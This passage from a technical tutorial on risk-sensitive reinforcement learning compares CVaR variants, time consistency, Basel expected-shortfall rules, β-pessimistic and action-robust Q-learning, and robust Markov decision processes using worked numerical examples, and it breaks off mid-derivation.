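The α-value fails the last property, which is why, at α = 0.0015, the agent preferred one double stake on option B to two independent runs. With CVaR at the same α, the double stake is worth −113.3 and the two runs −80.1, so the agent spreads its risk over the two runs.

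The exponential criterion fails the last two properties for the same reason. At θ = 0.02, option B is worth 9.68, but a double stake is worth 17.39 instead of 19.36. This may not be a fault. A company that can absorb a loss of 90 may not survive a loss of 180, so its owners could reasonably value a double stake at less than twice a single one. Many theorists therefore drop homogeneity and require only that a risk measure be convex, which means that mixing two positions never makes the risk worse than the average of the two. The exponential criterion is convex. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite a result that CVaR is the least cautious convex measure that never rates a gamble above its α-value.

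Coherence rules out criteria that penalise diversification or depend on the unit of reward. It does not determine how cautious a designer should be, since the mean and the worst case are both coherent.

### The change in bank regulation

Banking regulators have made the same move from the α-value to CVaR. Banks must hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and currencies they trade, and for years the rules used value-at-risk to set the amount. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing it with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, because it "better captures 'tail risk'". The proposal followed the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Revised market risk framework* (2017), weaknesses in the old rules had left banks with far too little capital for their trading positions.

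The Basel Committee adopted the change in January 2016 and kept it when it revised the rules. The Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) again justifies the change on the grounds that value-at-risk measures extreme losses poorly. Banks that use their own models must calculate expected shortfall daily at the 97.5th percentile, which is an α of 0.025. At that level, option B has an α-value of 10 and a CVaR of 6.

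*EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the European Commission adopted temporary measures to offset the new rules' effect on capital for three years from January 2027. The Commission was concerned that other major economies' delays in adopting the rules would put European banks at a disadvantage, but it did not object to expected shortfall itself.

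### A plan that stops looking best

A trading portfolio can be judged once, at the end of the day, but an agent that acts over many steps may revise its plan partway through.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1. After its first move, the agent receives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it reaches a second state, where it can stop with a reward of 0 or take a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

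| | CVaR judged from the start | CVaR judged from the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.7 | −2 |

Judged from the start, the better plan is to gamble if the second state comes up. But an agent that reaches that state and applies the criterion again will stop instead.

This happens because the runs that reach the second state are the worst tenth of all runs. Measured from the start, CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore the average result in that state, which is 0.7 for the gamble. An agent that applies α = 0.1 again after reaching the state averages only the worst tenth of those runs, which is the worst 1% of all runs.

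*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time-consistent if its remaining part is still optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. Expected return always has a time-consistent optimal policy, but static CVaR, which applies CVaR once to the whole return, may not.

Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel find such criteria questionable in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*. An agent in the second state knows that it did not receive the 2, yet the plan to gamble makes sense only because it might have. The agent's choice therefore depends on an outcome that can no longer happen.

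The answer depends on whose risk it is. Suppose a company runs thousands of these agents and cares about the worst tenth of all its runs. Those runs average 0.7 if the agents gamble and 0 if they stop, so the company is better off with agents that keep to the plan. Someone who runs the task once and has just reached the second state has much less reason to follow the original plan.

Consistency can also lower the mean return. Defourny and colleagues work through a two-step problem in which the agent maximises its mean return, but the return must be positive with a probability of at least 0.5. The best policy has a mean of 1.32. If the agent has to meet the same requirement separately in each intermediate state, the mean falls to 1.29. The drop is larger, from 1.12 to 0.92, if the agent may not choose actions at random.

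Time consistency is also not enough to identify a good policy. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* shows that, under certain assumptions, one can construct step-by-step risk measures that make any policy time-consistent, as long as no other policy beats it everywhere.

### Tracking the reward so far

An agent can still find the best plan for static CVaR by working backwards. Bäuerle and Ott showed how in 2011, using the target b from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Once b is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall, and the Bellman equation works for expectations. The agent does need to know how much of the target remains. In the version that Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use for tasks without discounting, the equation is

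V(s, b) = min over a of E[ V(s′, b − r) ]

At the end of the task, V equals the remaining target, or 0 if the agent has met it. The last step is to choose the initial b that maximises b − V(s, b)/α.

In Gagne and Dayan's example, suppose the target is 1. In the second state, stopping leaves a shortfall of 1, while the gamble leaves an expected shortfall of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the agent gambles. From the start, the expected shortfall is 0.03, and the CVaR is 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7. With a target of 0, the agent would stop and the result would be 0, so it sets its target at 1. Unless it later chooses a new target, it has no reason to change its plan, because it is minimising an ordinary expectation.

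Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend this idea. They call the running total of rewards the "stock", and their method computes a whole distribution of returns for each combination of state and stock. With discounting, the stock changes at each step by

c ← (c + r) / γ

where the initial stock is minus the target. Dividing by γ expresses past rewards in the units of the current step. This does not disturb the choice of action under CVaR, because all shortfalls grow by the same factor. The same method can maximise other expected utilities or keep a quantity near a set level.

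They also built a neural-network agent that uses the stock. In the video game Pong, one trained agent could finish with various requested scores, depending on its starting stock. The aim was to hit a score, so this tests tracking in a large problem more than it tests CVaR.

Tracking enlarges the problem, as it did for a cap on costs, but some tasks don't need it. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that an agent needs no extra memory if it only has to decide when to stop and its entire reward depends on the state and time at which it stops. Someone choosing when to sell a house is in roughly this position, because there is only one payment.

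Another approach is to track the tail probability instead of the reward. In the two-step example, α would rise from 0.1 at the start to 1 in the second state, where the agent would maximise the mean. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes static CVaR as a criterion whose α changes with what happens. But the state and current α may not be enough to determine the best action. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a problem in which runs that begin with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a current α of 0.5, but each requires a different action there, so no single policy based on the state and current α can be optimal for all three.

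### Applying CVaR at every step

The other response is to nest the criterion, as with exponential utility:

V(s) = max over a of CVaR of [ r + γV(s′) ]

Iterated CVaR, as Du and colleagues call it, takes the CVaR over the possible next states at each step, always with the same α. The agent needs no memory of past rewards, and its policy is time-consistent. In Gagne and Dayan's example, it plans to stop in the second state and does so.

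But the pessimism of nested CVaR compounds with each step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) has an example with four equally likely final states, in which the worst half of runs have costs of 2 or 4, so static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 3. If the agent reaches the final states through two fair coin tosses, nested CVaR is 4, because it keeps only the worse result of each toss. After ten tosses, it would reflect only the worst of 1,024 equally likely runs.

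The same thing happens to option B if its loss occurs only when three safeguards fail one after another, each with probability 0.1. The probability of the loss is still 0.001, and static CVaR at α = 0.1 is still 9. But the nested criterion averages over the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, which is exactly the failure of the next safeguard, so B's nested value is −90. An agent using this criterion would accept a certain loss of 89 to avoid B. Gagne and Dayan give a similar example, in which the nested agent takes a sure −4 to avoid an extremely small chance of −5.

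The result therefore depends on how the designer divides the task into steps. If the designer models the three safeguards as one event, the nested value is 9 again. The designer could raise α to about 0.46, the cube root of 0.1, which also gives 9 for the three-step version. But a loss of the same size and probability in a single step would then get too little weight, and B would be worth 9.78.

The can-collecting robot shows how quickly the effect builds up in a long task. With γ = 0.9, the nested agent searches on a low battery if α is above about 0.41. Below that, it waits for people to bring it cans, which is the minimax policy. It never recharges, although an agent using the nested exponential criterion does over a wide range of θ. Static CVaR is milder at α = 0.4. Under it, always searching has a value of at least 13.6 from a high battery, which is higher than the waiting policy's mean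 of 11.82.

Static and nested CVaR can also lead to different decisions when a choice is repeated. At α = 0.05, a single run of B is worth 8 under both criteria, less than the 9 from option A, so the agent refuses it. Over a thousand runs, B's losses average out, and its static CVaR is about 9,650, more than the 9,000 from A. Its nested CVaR is only 8,000, so an agent using that criterion still chooses A.

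Du and colleagues recommend static CVaR for fields such as finance, where a bad outcome is costly but not fatal, and iterated CVaR where the agent must avoid catastrophic states at every stage, as with an unmanned helicopter that may fail to carry out the intended action at any moment. Iterated CVaR makes the agent more cautious about dangers that build up over several steps, but it does not limit the probability of a disaster. Deng and colleagues' claim that it prevents the agent from entering catastrophic states at any point is therefore too strong. At α = 0.2, option B is worth 9.5 at each step, so an agent using iterated CVaR takes it every time, and in a thousand steps it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one loss.

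Delage says that static criteria are easy to interpret but may violate consistency, while nested criteria are consistent but can be hard to interpret. Ease of interpretation is a serious advantage for a designer who has to explain the setting to an operator or regulator. Either of them can estimate the average of the worst 5 per cent of runs from records, but they can't estimate a nested value that way.

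Both versions approach minimax as α falls to 0, but static CVaR can require a much smaller α to reach it. The nested criterion becomes Heger's minimax equation once α is no greater than the smallest nonzero transition probability, which is 0.1 for the can robot. Static CVaR equals the worst return only when α is no greater than the probability of the worst run, which in a long task may be far below one in a trillion.

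### What a small α costs in samples

CVaR depends on the worst outcomes, so most of an agent's experience contributes little to estimating it. Suppose an agent tries option B 1,000 times and estimates its CVaR at α = 0.01 by averaging the ten worst results. The estimate is 10 if the agent sees no losses, 0 if it sees one, and −10 if it sees two. The agent has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no losses, in which case it wrongly prefers B to A.

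Wang and colleagues show that this difficulty is unavoidable. They measure an algorithm's regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best static CVaR over K episodes, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With S states and A actions, there are problems on which every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

√(S × A × K / α)

An agent therefore needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/α to keep its average regret per episode below a given level. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies that number by 100.

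The proof uses pairs of actions that are hard to tell apart but have quite different CVaRs. For example, suppose success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0, and one action fails in 1 per cent of tries and another in 0.9 per cent. Their means differ by 0.001, but at α = 0.01 their CVaRs are 0 and 0.1. An agent would need to try each action roughly 70,000 times to clearly distinguish the difference in failure rates from chance.

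Wang and colleagues' algorithm matches the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors, if returns vary continuously and no return in the range is too unlikely. Without these conditions, its guarantee scales as 1/α instead of 1/√α. Option B does not meet them because it has two separate outcomes, and neither do many problems with a single catastrophic failure.

For iterated CVaR, the cost depends heavily on how the agent gets its data. If the agent can sample any transition from a simulator, as Deng and colleagues assume, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with a number of samples of the order of

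S × A / [ (1 − γ)⁴ α² ε² ]

They also prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed, which grows as 1/α when α is small. Halving α therefore at least doubles the number of samples needed in the hardest problems, and at most quadruples the number in their guarantee. If α is at least γ, the number needed is of the same order as for expected return.

Du and colleagues study an agent without such a simulator, which has to reach dangerous states by acting. Their bound on its regret includes an extra factor of up to 1/√(α^(H−1)) for a task of H steps, or about 30,000 when α = 0.1 and H = 10. The factor cannot exceed the inverse square root of the probability of reaching the rarest reachable state, and they prove that some dependence on that probability is unavoidable. An agent whose objective depends most on states it almost never visits has to spend most of its time trying to reach them,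 so a simulator is especially valuable when α is small.

These bounds on the number of samples grow without limit as α approaches 0, even though the minimax problem at that limit can be solved with a finite number. A minimax learner only has to see each possible transition once, while a CVaR learner has to estimate how often the bad ones occur.

CVaR also lacks a simple update rule like the one in Q-learning. An agent can learn a mean by minimising squared errors, and a quantile by moving its estimate up and down in fixed steps. Delage cites a 2015 result by Bellini and Bignozzi that expectiles are the only coherent criteria an agent can learn by minimising a single score. An expectile is the value at which deviations above and below it balance when those below get extra weight. Neuneier and Mihatsch's reweighted Q-learning therefore learns a nested expectile. CVaR is not an expectile, so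 an agent learning it from samples must also estimate something else, such as the target b or the whole distribution of returns.

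## β-pessimistic Q-learning: planning for loss of control

A robot that walks along a ledge and always takes the right step never falls. Its returns contain no losses, so minimax, the exponential criterion, the α-value and CVaR all rate the ledge as safe. β-pessimistic Q-learning, which Gaskett proposed in 2003, gives the ledge a lower value because one wrong step there would be fatal.

García and Fernández and Law both describe the method. It differs from ordinary Q-learning only in how the agent values the next state:

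Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ( (1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′) ) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum and the minimum are both taken over the agent's next actions a′. (The formula printed in García and Fernández omits the final −Q(s, a), without which the estimates would not converge. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) give the full formula in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*.) With β = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. With a higher β, the agent values each action as if, at every later step, it would lose control with probability β and take the worst action.

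A small change to the rare-loss example shows the effect. Suppose option B no longer depends on chance but leads to a ledge, where the right action pays 10 and the wrong one pays −90. Under expected return the ledge is worth 10, because the agent will take the right action. Under Gaskett's rule, without discounting, it is worth

(1 − β) × 10 + β × (−90) = 10 − 100β

so the agent prefers the sure 9 of option A once β exceeds 0.01. If the ledge requires ten right actions in a row, β only has to exceed about 0.001.

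In the original example, the agent chooses option B at every β. The loss comes from chance, which the update averages just as Q-learning does, and the run ends before the agent can make a mistake. Repeating the choice doesn't change this preference, because A and B both lead to the same next choice, so the minimum lowers their values equally.

### Average luck and bad decisions

García and Fernández and Law both write that β = 1 gives the minimax algorithm, but the result is not Heger's criterion. Once learning has finished, Heger's values satisfy

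Q̂(s, a) = min over s′ of [ r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) ]

while Gaskett's values with β = 1 satisfy

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Heger's agent assumes it will choose good actions and plans for their worst possible outcomes, whereas Gaskett's agent plans for average outcomes but assumes that every action after the one it is about to choose will be the worst available.

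The two can lead to opposite policies. These are the can-collecting robot's values on a low battery, with γ = 0.9:

| | Search | Wait for cans | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (ordinary Q-learning) | 15.70 | 15.13 | 14.84 |
| β = 0.5 | 12.41 | 11.82 | 11.65 |
| β = 1 | 9.69 | 9.10 | 9.00 |
| Heger's minimax | 6.90 | 10.00 | 9.90 |

Raising β lowers all the values but never changes the decision. The robot keeps searching, as it did under expected return. The update averages over chance outcomes such as a flat battery, and none of the robot's own actions is bad enough to be worth guarding against.

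Mahajan and Seymour describe β as the weight on the worst possible future outcome relative to the best. Strictly, the minimum is the value of the worst action, which is an average over outcomes.

### Hurwicz's rule and the daring factor

The confusion may come from the method's origin. Law writes that Gaskett based it on Hurwicz's rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Like Wald's rule, it is meant for people who cannot assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. They score each decision as

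(1 − w) × its best result + w × its worst result

where w is their degree of pessimism. With w = 1 this is Wald's rule, and with w = 0 it is pure optimism. For the doctor who cannot tell which of two diseases a patient has, drug X scores 90 − 70w and drug Y scores 60 − 10w, so the doctor should choose X if w is below 0.5.

Gaskett's formula has the same form as Hurwicz's rule, but its best and worst cases are different. Hurwicz's rule combines the best and worst states of the world for a fixed decision, whereas β-pessimistic Q-learning combines the best and worst decisions the agent could make in each state it might reach, then averages over those states.

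Another extension of Q-learning, inspired by fear, is closer to Hurwicz's rule. It is meant for actions like parachuting, which usually go well but occasionally do serious harm. The agent stores each action's average value and worst result, and a "daring factor" d weights the two. If the score is d times the average plus 1 − d times the worst result, option B is worth 9.90d − 90(1 − d), and the agent chooses it only if d is above 0.991.

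The next table compares the rules on the original option B and the one-step ledge. Every rule except Gaskett's assumes that the agent will take the right action once it is on the ledge.

| Rule | Choice between A and B | Choice between A and the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | B | Ledge |
| Minimax | A | Ledge |
| Hurwicz, weight w on the worst result | A if w is above 0.01 | Ledge at every w |
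| Daring factor d | A if d is below 0.991 | Ledge at every d |
| β-pessimistic Q-learning | B at every β | A if β is above 0.01 |

A designer who fears both bad luck and mistakes therefore can't get protection against both by adjusting β alone.

### The cliff experiment

Gaskett compared β-pessimistic Q-learning with Heger's Q̂-learning on a grid beside a cliff, where moves had random effects. Law, who gives a fuller account of the results, reports that the Q̂-learning agent learned to jump off the cliff from the start square when it always took the action that looked best.

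Under minimax, jumping at once is the best policy if every route might end in a fall. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and ends the run. Jumping at once gives a total of −100, while walking five steps and then falling gives −105, so jumping has the better worst case.

When the agent sometimes took random actions to explore, Q̂-learning instead found a path very close to the edge, possibly because it treats a fall as inevitable, so keeping away from the edge only adds penalized steps before the fall.

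With β = 0.5, Gaskett's own method was about as pessimistic, but its agent did reach the goal in some cases. That may seem surprising for a setting halfway between Q-learning and the extreme. However, β applies again at every step. The chance of at least one hostile action in ten steps is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9 per cent

and even with β = 0.1 it is 65 per cent. On a ledge where any hostile action is fatal, an agent with β = 0.5 plans as if it had one chance in a thousand of surviving ten steps.

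A simpler cliff shows why such an agent might still reach the goal sometimes. Suppose a robot is on a straight ledge, n squares from the goal, and can either walk forward or jump. The costs are the same as before, and nothing is left to chance. With β = 0.5 and no discounting, as long as the robot would keep walking from the squares ahead, the value of walking is

−102 + 101 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

The value of walking from six squares away is −98.84, better than the −100 for jumping, so the robot walks and reaches the goal. From seven squares away, the value of walking is −100.42, so the robot jumps. With β = 0.1, the robot walks from up to 23 squares away.

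If the robot is in full control, jumping makes no sense, because walking seven squares would cost only 7. It jumps because, under its pessimistic value estimates, it will fall anyway and walking first only adds to the cost. Q̂-learning leads to the same mistake, but with β-pessimistic Q-learning the designer can prevent it by choosing a lower β.

To choose β, a designer can start from the chance of losing control at least once in a whole run. If this is q and the run has n steps, then

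β = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n)

For a 1 per cent chance of losing control over 100 steps, β should be about 0.0001. If the designer divides the same task into 1,000 steps, β should be about 0.00001.

### How danger spreads backwards

Too high a β can also make an agent avoid places that are nowhere near a cliff. Suppose a corridor leads to a drop that costs 100, and the agent can turn back safely from any square. Under ordinary Q-learning, every square has a value of 0, because the agent can always turn back later. If it would take k wrong actions in a row to fall, β-pessimistic Q-learning gives the square a value of

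−100 × βᵏ

Three wrong actions away, that is −12.5 with β = 0.5 and −0.1 with β = 0.1.

Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) use this effect to model anxiety in *Anxiety, avoidance, and sequential evaluation*. They propose that unrealistically pessimistic assumptions can account for a range of anxiety symptoms. Mahajan and Seymour explain that in this model, a high β represents the belief that one will fail to avoid a threat later. Fear and avoidance then spread to situations far from the threat. A person who trusted their own later choices could approach the same situations calmly.

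This interpretation fits the formula better than Hurwicz's rule does, because β measures how much the agent distrusts its own future actions. It also gives a way to test whether β is too high. The pessimism is reasonable if the agent loses control as often as β implies; otherwise, the agent gives up rewards for no extra safety.

The method also depends on which actions the designer lists. If a robot has an action that can wreck it anywhere, such as releasing its own battery, every square is as dangerous as the ledge. Keeping away from the ledge then gives no protection, so the agent tries to finish quickly. The designer should leave that action out of the minimum over actions if a fault could never trigger it.

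### Attackers and faults with a known probability

In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) assume that an attacker or a fault takes control at each step with a probability that the designer knows or can estimate. If the attacker always picks the lowest-valued action, their update is the same as Gaskett's, with β as the probability of attack. They describe their method as comparable to Gaskett's but more general.

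Their "κ-operator" allows any number of possible controllers:

V(s) = Σ over controllers σ of p(σ | s) Σ over a of σ(a | s) Q(s, a)

Here p(σ | s) is the probability that controller σ is in charge in state s, and σ(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a. One controller is the agent itself, and another might be an attacker or a broken component that acts at random. Because p(σ | s) can differ between states, a designer can, for example, model faults as more likely on rough ground.

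Gaskett's formula treats every loss of control as an attack, so it exaggerates the danger from random faults. On a ledge where one of four moves leads over the edge, an attacker who takes over with probability 0.1 at each step creates a 10 per cent chance of a fall per step. A random fault with the same probability creates a 2.5 per cent chance. Over ten steps, these chances rise to about 65 and 22 per cent.

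Klima and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the correct robust values for any fixed probability of attack. Their proof uses Szepesvári and Littman's theorem, which applies because a weighted average of the maximum and the minimum, like either one alone, cannot increase the largest error in the estimates. Klima and colleagues also proved that if the assumed probability of attack gradually falls to 0, the estimates converge to those of ordinary Q-learning.

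The experiments used two small grids, where each move gives a reward of −1 and a disaster gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. In the first, the agent walks beside a cliff. In the second, two agents steer one robot around puddles, with one controlling vertical moves and the other horizontal moves. The experiments did not use discounting, although the convergence proof requires γ < 1.

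On the puddle grid, ordinary Q-learning found a path of six moves. With the assumed probability of attack set to 0.01, the robust version also took six moves but stayed further from the puddles. At 0.1, it took a safer path of eight moves.

Klima and colleagues then trained each method for 100,000 episodes without attacks and tested it for 50,000 episodes with them. The probability of attack per state ranged from 0.001 to 0.2, and the robust methods were given the true value in advance. On the puddle grid, the robust form of Q-learning did best across the whole range. On the cliff grid, the robust methods compared well overall but were sometimes no better than two standard methods that account for the agent's own exploratory moves. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the grid's few safe routes.

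These tests favour the robust methods, because the attackers behave exactly as those methods assume and the standard methods don't account for attackers at all. In a more informative test, the robust methods assumed an attack probability of 0.1 while the true one varied between 0.025 and 0.2. They still beat the standard methods on the puddle grid, and on the cliff grid they did about as well as the better standard method. This is encouraging for a designer whose estimate is wrong by a factor of two or four, but estimates for rare faults can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

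The agent can prepare for attacks without experiencing any, but it still has to learn how bad its own worst actions are, because the minimum comes from its own estimates. In these experiments the agent took a random action one time in ten during training, so it could learn about the cliff by stepping off it. If its estimate for stepping off starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first fall lowers the estimate only to about −10, and it takes 22 falls to bring it below −90. As with Q̂-learning, a real robot would need a simulator or a designer to supply this knowledge.

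The method also assumes that each loss of control lasts one step and does not make the next more likely. Real faults often last longer. Suppose a robot stays three moves from an edge and loses control with probability 0.1 per step. If losses are independent, the chance of three in a row, starting at a given step, is 0.001. If a jammed motor always takes three steps to clear, the first failure is enough to send the robot over, so the chance is 0.1. In *Learning robust policies when losing control*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018) had earlier compared an involuntary loss of control to a malicious "option", the reinforcement learning term for a course of action that can last several steps. Modelling persistent faults properly requires the state to include who is in control.

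García and Fernández's survey lists Gaskett's method among the worst-case criteria that deal with chance. But Klima and colleagues place their method between worst-case criteria that deal with a wrong model and criteria that subtract a penalty for risk, depending on the controllers. The same update can therefore fall under three of the survey's headings.

### Action-robust reinforcement learning

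Tessler and colleagues arrived at the same equation through game theory. In their first model, an adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability β. The agent chooses its policy to maximise the expected return, and the adversary chooses one to minimise it. Each of them affects a separate part of the average, so the value of a state works out as

V(s) = (1 − β) max Q(s, a) + β min Q(s, a)

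which is Gaskett's value for the next state. Tessler and colleagues proved that the agent always has a best policy that does not randomise, and that it makes no difference which player commits to a policy first.

In their second model, which needs continuous actions such as forces or steering angles, the adversary changes the agent's action at every step instead of occasionally replacing it. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the robot carries out

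(1 − β)a + βb

Tessler and colleagues compare this to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

In the second model, the agent may need to randomise. Suppose a robot has to steer around an obstacle straight ahead. Steering ranges from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and the reward is the square of the steering the robot actually carries out. With β = 0.1, if the robot always steers hard right, the adversary always pulls left, so the resulting steering is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between hard left and hard right, the adversary cannot know which way to pull, and the expected reward is at least 0.81.

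For the first model, Tessler and colleagues find the best policy by repeatedly computing the agent's best response to a fixed adversary, then switching the adversary to the actions that look worst under the resulting values. With γ = 0.9, each round removes at least 10 per cent of the remaining error. In a variant, the adversary moves only part of the way towards its new policy. If it moves a tenth of the way, each round is guaranteed to remove only 1 per cent of the remaining error, but they expect this variant to be less sensitive to errors in the estimated values.

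Tessler and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks and tested it on simulated robots. The resulting policies coped with sudden disturbances and changes in the robot's mass. They also performed better than ordinarily trained policies when there were no disturbances. A robust criterion cannot improve on the best possible average return, so ordinary training must have fallen short of it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that robustness to actions acts as a form of regularisation, discouraging solutions that fit the training conditions too closely.

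*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) applies the first model to learning in episodes with a fixed number of steps. The adversary takes control with at most a given probability. For planning, this is the same as taking control with exactly that probability, because an adversary gains nothing by interfering less often.

A hostile action changes where the agent goes next, so one can also treat it as an error in the transition probabilities. Tessler and colleagues proved that the best policy in their first model also has the best worst-case performance over a certain set of environments. But these environments include only changes that some action of the agent could have caused. If the true probability of option B's loss is 0.02 instead of 0.001, B's mean falls to 8, below option A's 9. An agent trained against hostile actions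 with the probability set to 0.001 would still choose B.

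## Worst case over models: robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process deals directly with errors in the transition probabilities, such as a wrong figure for option B's loss. The designer states a set of transition models that might be true, called the uncertainty set, and the agent solves

max over π of min over P of E_P[R]

Here π is a policy, P is a model in the set, and E_P[R] is the policy's expected return if P is the true model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to 1973.

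Suppose the designer knows only that the probability of option B's loss is between 0.0005 and 0.02. The lowest possible mean of B is then 8, so the agent takes A. If the upper limit were below 0.01, it would take B. Within each model the agent still averages over good and bad luck, so it would also take B if the loss were known to have probability 0.001. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes this as natural for a policy that will run many times, because good and bad luck average out over the runs.

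The designer usually builds the set from data, counting how often each transition occurred and letting its probability differ from the observed frequency by a margin that shrinks as the count grows. If this procedure has a 95 per cent chance of producing a set that contains the true model, the policy's true expected return has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no lower than the worst-case value the agent calculated.

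### Choosing the worst model state by state

The ordinary Bellman equation works because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. To find the worst model in the same way, an imaginary adversary has to be able to choose the transition probabilities in each state separately too. A set that allows this is called rectangular. In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, studied sets in which the adversary has a free choice for every pair of state and action. The robust Bellman equation is then

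V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [ r + γV(s′) ]

where 𝒫(s, a) contains the allowed distributions of the next state after action a in state s. If it contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary equation. If it contains every distribution over the possible next states, the equation is Heger's minimax one.

With γ = 0.9, the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery if the set's highest probability of the battery going flat is below about 0.20. Above that, it recharges. The robot instead waits for people to bring it cans, as it does under minimax, if the set allows a search on a low battery to flatten it every time and a search on a high battery to drain it to low more than about 89 per cent of the time.

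Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. Suppose a robot makes a round trip in a steady wind of unknown direction. Each leg takes 10 minutes with the wind and 20 against it, so the trip takes 30 minutes whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set lets the wind blow against the robot on both legs, so the worst case becomes 40 minutes.

Grand-Clément gives an example in which the link between states also changes the best policy. In a slightly simplified version, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and an unknown number p between 0 and 1 affects both. In the first state, its best action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. In the second, it can decline a bet and receive 0, or accept and receive 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet, its expected return is 0.25 for every p, because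 raising p lowers its expected reward in the first state and raises it by the same amount in the second. With a rectangular set, the adversary can use p = 1 in the first state and p = 0 in the second, so the agent can guarantee only 0, which it does by declining the bet.

Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. One compromise, called "lightning does not strike twice" and described in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, limits how many times the model may depart from its nominal values. Another uses a short list of complete models, which preserves the links between states but rules out solving the problem one state at a time. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that if a Bellman-type equation can solve a problem with a non-rectangular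 set, and rewards do not depend on the next state, then some rectangular set gives exactly the same values.

A weaker kind of rectangularity separates the states but lets the actions within a state share a parameter. The agent may then have to randomise. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, while the other action leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the best policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 every time, and its worst-case return is 2.37 with γ = 0.9. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy has exactly that return when p = 0.5.

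If p has to be either 0 or 1, the agent can do much better by remembering. It tosses a coin once, sees which state it reaches, and from then on knows which action is good. This raises its worst-case return to 4.29. A robust agent can therefore sometimes resolve its uncertainty by learning, but in this case the robust Bellman equation gives only the best policy without memory. Grand-Clément proves that memory is unnecessary if the set is also closed and convex, so that it includes every mixture of its models.

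### Relative entropy and the exponential criterion

The exponential criterion, which assumes that the model is right, turns out to be a robust criterion as well. The adversary may replace the nominal distribution P with any other distribution Q, but a penalty makes large changes unattractive. The penalty is based on relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) )

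This is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives a positive probability to something that P rules out. The identity is

−(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θR)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/θ) D(Q‖P) }

To prove it, define a distribution Q* that multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(−θR) and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

Q*(x) = P(x) exp(−θR(x)) / E_P[exp(−θR)]

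Substituting this into the definition of D(Q‖Q*) and rearranging gives, for every Q,

E_Q[R] + (1/θ) D(Q‖P) = −(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θR)] + (1/θ) D(Q‖Q*)

The first term on the right does not depend on Q. The second is never negative and is 0 only when Q = Q*. The adversary's best choice is therefore Q*, and the minimum is the exponential criterion.

At θ = 0.05, Q* multiplies the weight of option B's loss by exp(5), or about 148, relative to the normal payout. After rescaling, the probability of the loss rises from 0.1 per cent to 12.9 per cent. The mean of B under Q* is −2.93, the relative entropy is 0.509, and the penalty is 0.509/0.05 = 10.18. The mean and the penalty add up to 7.25, the certainty equivalent of B. The agent's implied probability of the loss rises steeply with θ, from 0.27 per cent at θ = 0.01 to 3.7 per cent at the switching point of 0.0364 and 96 per cent at θ = 0.1.

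Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012), extended the identity to tasks with many steps. The relative entropy between two distributions over whole runs is the expected sum of the relative entropies at each step. The adversary can therefore choose its distribution one step at a time and pay the penalty as it goes. Without discounting, this gives

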